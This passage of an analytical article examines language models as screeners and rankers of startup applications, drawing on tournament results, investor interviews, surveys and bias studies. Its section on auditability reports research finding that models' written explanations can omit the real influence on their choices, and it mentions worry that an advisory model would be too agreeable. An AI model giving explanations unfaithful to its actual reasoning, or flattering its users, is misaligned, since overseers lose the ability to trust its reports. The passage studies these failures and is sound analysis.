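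Ruling out weak applications can be valuable by itself. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes Davenport's study of $9 billion in venture investments, many of them in startups that an algorithm could identify as likely to fail. Davenport calculated that investors would have earned $900 million more by putting that money into stocks or bonds.

A fund would also have to adapt the tournament's method. Comparing every pair of 1,000 applications in both orders takes 999,000 comparisons. If each application were compared only 58 times, as in the tournament, the total would be 29,000, less than twice the number Csaszar and colleagues ran across all their models. They didn't test how accurate a ranking based on such a small share of the pairs would be.

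### What investors use AI for now

Some venture capital firms already screen on this scale. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) is based on 30 interviews, conducted between May and December 2025, with people at firms that use AI substantially. One firm's system cuts about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. Some firms let more weak startups through to avoid filtering out unusual founders.

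After screening, the firms use AI to draft investment memos, check contracts and look for weak arguments. Nearly all of them leave the final decision to people, who also meet the founders. Some firms had tried personality tests and trait scores based on pitch transcripts, but found them too noisy to be useful. Others had considered asking a model for an advisory vote, but worried that it would be too agreeable to give an independent opinion.

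Two firms had gone further. At one, the partners consider only deals that the model rates favourably. The other invests entirely by algorithm, but only alongside a lead investor and on terms set in advance.

Hellmann and colleagues sought out heavy users of AI, so their interviews can't show how common any of this is. Survey estimates vary widely. According to Affinity's *10 AI tools transforming venture capital in 2026*, 82% of firms use AI to research potential deals, but Affinity sells software to these firms. In a survey by PitchBook (2025) and the conference organiser Web Summit, the most common uses were summarising due diligence material (34%) and finding relevant deals (26%). Some of the gap probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

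The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Investing Landscape*, published on 11 February 2026, summarises a roundtable discussion with investors who specialise in AI. Tech Times called it a survey of venture capitalists, but it gives neither the number of participants nor any percentages. The participants said that AI tools lead to better-informed decisions but don't replace human judgment, and that building relationships and assessing a company's leaders remain human work. These investors had no obvious reason to belittle AI, but they did have a reason to think their own jobs were safe. Although their comments are good evidence of how they divide work between people and AI, they are weak evidence that dividing it this way produces better investments.

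### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

A firm may want a person to check the model's choices because it expects better forecasts. The tournament's results give little reason to expect that from a reviewer who knows less than the model and has only the same summary. A firm may also want someone to answer for the decision, prevent unfair treatment or notice that the world has changed, but the tournament didn't test any of these.

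The investors Hellmann and colleagues interviewed stressed that the institutions whose money they invest are backing the partners, not a model, and expect the partners to explain their decisions. Some regulated firms also need a person's documented approval. These reasons for human review would still apply if it made the forecasts slightly worse. To limit that loss, a firm could let the reviewer stop an investment for specified reasons, such as suspected fraud, but not reorder the whole list.

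Unfairness is harder to deal with, because an accurate forecast can be unfair. If backers pledge less to some founders because of who they are, a model that predicts pledges well will rank those founders lower. The tournament left names out of its summaries and scored forecasts only on accuracy.

A firm also can't assume it knows which way a model is biased. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compared ten models and found gender bias in many of them, with large differences between models. It cites an earlier evaluation in which 12 models tended to favour women over men. Neither study was about startups, but both give a firm reason to test the particular model it plans to use.

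A reviewer who reads one application at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern. Someone has to want to know whether it exists, and then compare rejection rates across many applications. Harvard Business School describes Alex Chan's experiment on loan decisions, in which people readily used an AI's predictions but were less keen to see explanations that might reveal unfairness.

A more practical problem is that conditions can change after a model's training cutoff. If a government then put a heavy import duty on electronics, a model without web search would keep rating gadgets as if they cost the same to make. A person who reads the news could correct this by adding a sentence to the prompt, without judging any individual gadget. Venture funds most need someone to watch for such changes, because their results arrive too slowly to warn them.

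### Whether written reasoning makes a decision auditable

Another advantage of using models, according to Csaszar and colleagues, is that they can write out an analysis, whereas an investor's gut feeling is hard to examine. Each model in the tournament wrote one before naming a winner, and a firm can keep that text, argue about it and use it to improve later decisions. The text is a useful record, but it doesn't establish why the model made its choice.

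In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper that Tang and Carson cite, researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. Some of the tournament's models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, also reason internally before they write a reply, so they may have made their choice before starting the 300-word analysis.

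The tournament's records would allow a similar test. When a model changed its choice after the two summaries swapped places, their order probably influenced at least one of its answers. If both analyses discuss only the products and their markets, they omit that influence.

A firm can also test the stated reasons directly. If a model's analysis cites an existing prototype as the reason for preferring the control ring, the firm can delete the prototype from the summary and run the comparison again. If the model still chooses the ring, the prototype probably wasn't decisive. The firm can't do this properly with an investor, who will remember the first version. Models are easier to audit than people in this respect, but the audit requires experiments like this one as well as reading the analysis.

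Written reasons can make human review less careful. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a 2024 health competition with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Evaluators who saw recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those working without AI. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as other evaluators.

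Versions of this study differ on whether recommendations with rationales help. A conference version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a newer version finds an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. With rationales, evaluators rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. In both versions, adding rationales made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. Decisions were judged by how closely they matched the panel's opinion, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

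MIT Solve later used an AI tool to screen real applications. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff checked 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. But in 53% of the cases where both the staff and the tool rejected an application, the staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. Overturning every rejection with a faulty reason would therefore have reversed about half of the rejections the staff considered correct. The tool's longer written rationales were better, and the staff judged 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

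### If many investors use the same model

A good forecast is worth less to an investor when every rival has it too. Csaszar and colleagues expect firms to compete instead on private data, the questions they ask and how quickly they act. Hellmann and colleagues' interviews provide some early evidence for this. Firms that subscribe to the same startup databases now see the same companies at the same time, so finding a company first is a short-lived advantage. Founders with several offers can then bargain for better terms. The interviewees were talking about finding startups, though, and a shared forecast of which ones will succeed might push prices up further.

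Funds that use the same model also make the same mistakes. In the example with 1,000 applications, a leading model misses the best one about a quarter of the time, and if five funds all use that model, they all miss it. Now suppose the five funds instead rely on people who are as accurate as the average investor in the tournament and whose mistakes are unrelated. Each fund misses the best application 77% of the time, but all five miss it only about 27% of the time (0.77⁵). Each fund does much better with the model, yet the best founder's chance of being noticed by at least one fund is almost the same. With more than five funds, the founder would be better off with the people. Real investors share some mistakes, which weakens the comparison but doesn't remove the problem of every fund missing the same application.

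Two funds that used different models would still shortlist many of the same applications. The rankings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini probably correlated at about 0.77. At that correlation, if each fund used one of these models to shortlist 50 applications, about 24 would be on both lists. Two people whose rankings correlate at 0.3 would have about seven in common.

Research on older machine learning suggests that data tools can make investors more conservative. Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* finds that venture capital firms that adopt such tools invest more in startups similar to earlier ones. Among these startups, the firms get better at avoiding failures but become less likely to back a rare major success. The tools looked for patterns in the records of past startups, according to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*. To separate cause from correlation, Bonelli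 used the arrival of Amazon's cloud services, which made software companies cheaper to start and gave some investors many more startups to screen.

Melissa Crumling counts a venture capital firm as data-driven from the year it hires its first data specialist, according to ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists*. Crumling found that these firms make about 20% more investments outside their usual regions and industries. Those startups are no more likely than the firms' other investments to get early follow-on funding, but the ones that survive the early rounds more often become major successes.

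Both findings could be true, since a firm might use data to find founders in places it used to ignore and still choose businesses that resemble past winners. Neither finding shows whether firms that use the same tool choose the same startups. Language models may behave differently from these older systems.

Some of Hellmann and colleagues' interviewees said that founders already adjust their websites and profiles to include the terms they think AI systems look for. Some investors see this as resourceful, while others have added checks. Robbins (2026) reports in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* that investors now also screen founders on how they use AI in emails and pitch decks.

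Models could be less accurate than they were in the tournament if applicants know a model will rank them and exaggerate. The Kickstarter creators were writing for backers and had no reason to expect that 19 models would rank their projects. If they had known, they could have described a rough prototype as nearly ready for production, and GPT-5's summary would probably have repeated the claim. Exaggeration would be less likely to work on a system that looks for outside evidence, as Tang and Carson's does.

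Researchers could measure the risk by asking a model to rewrite some of the 30 summaries to appeal to another model, without changing any facts. If the rewrite moved the charity app from 14th place into the top five, investors would have good reason to distrust rankings based on text that founders wrote.
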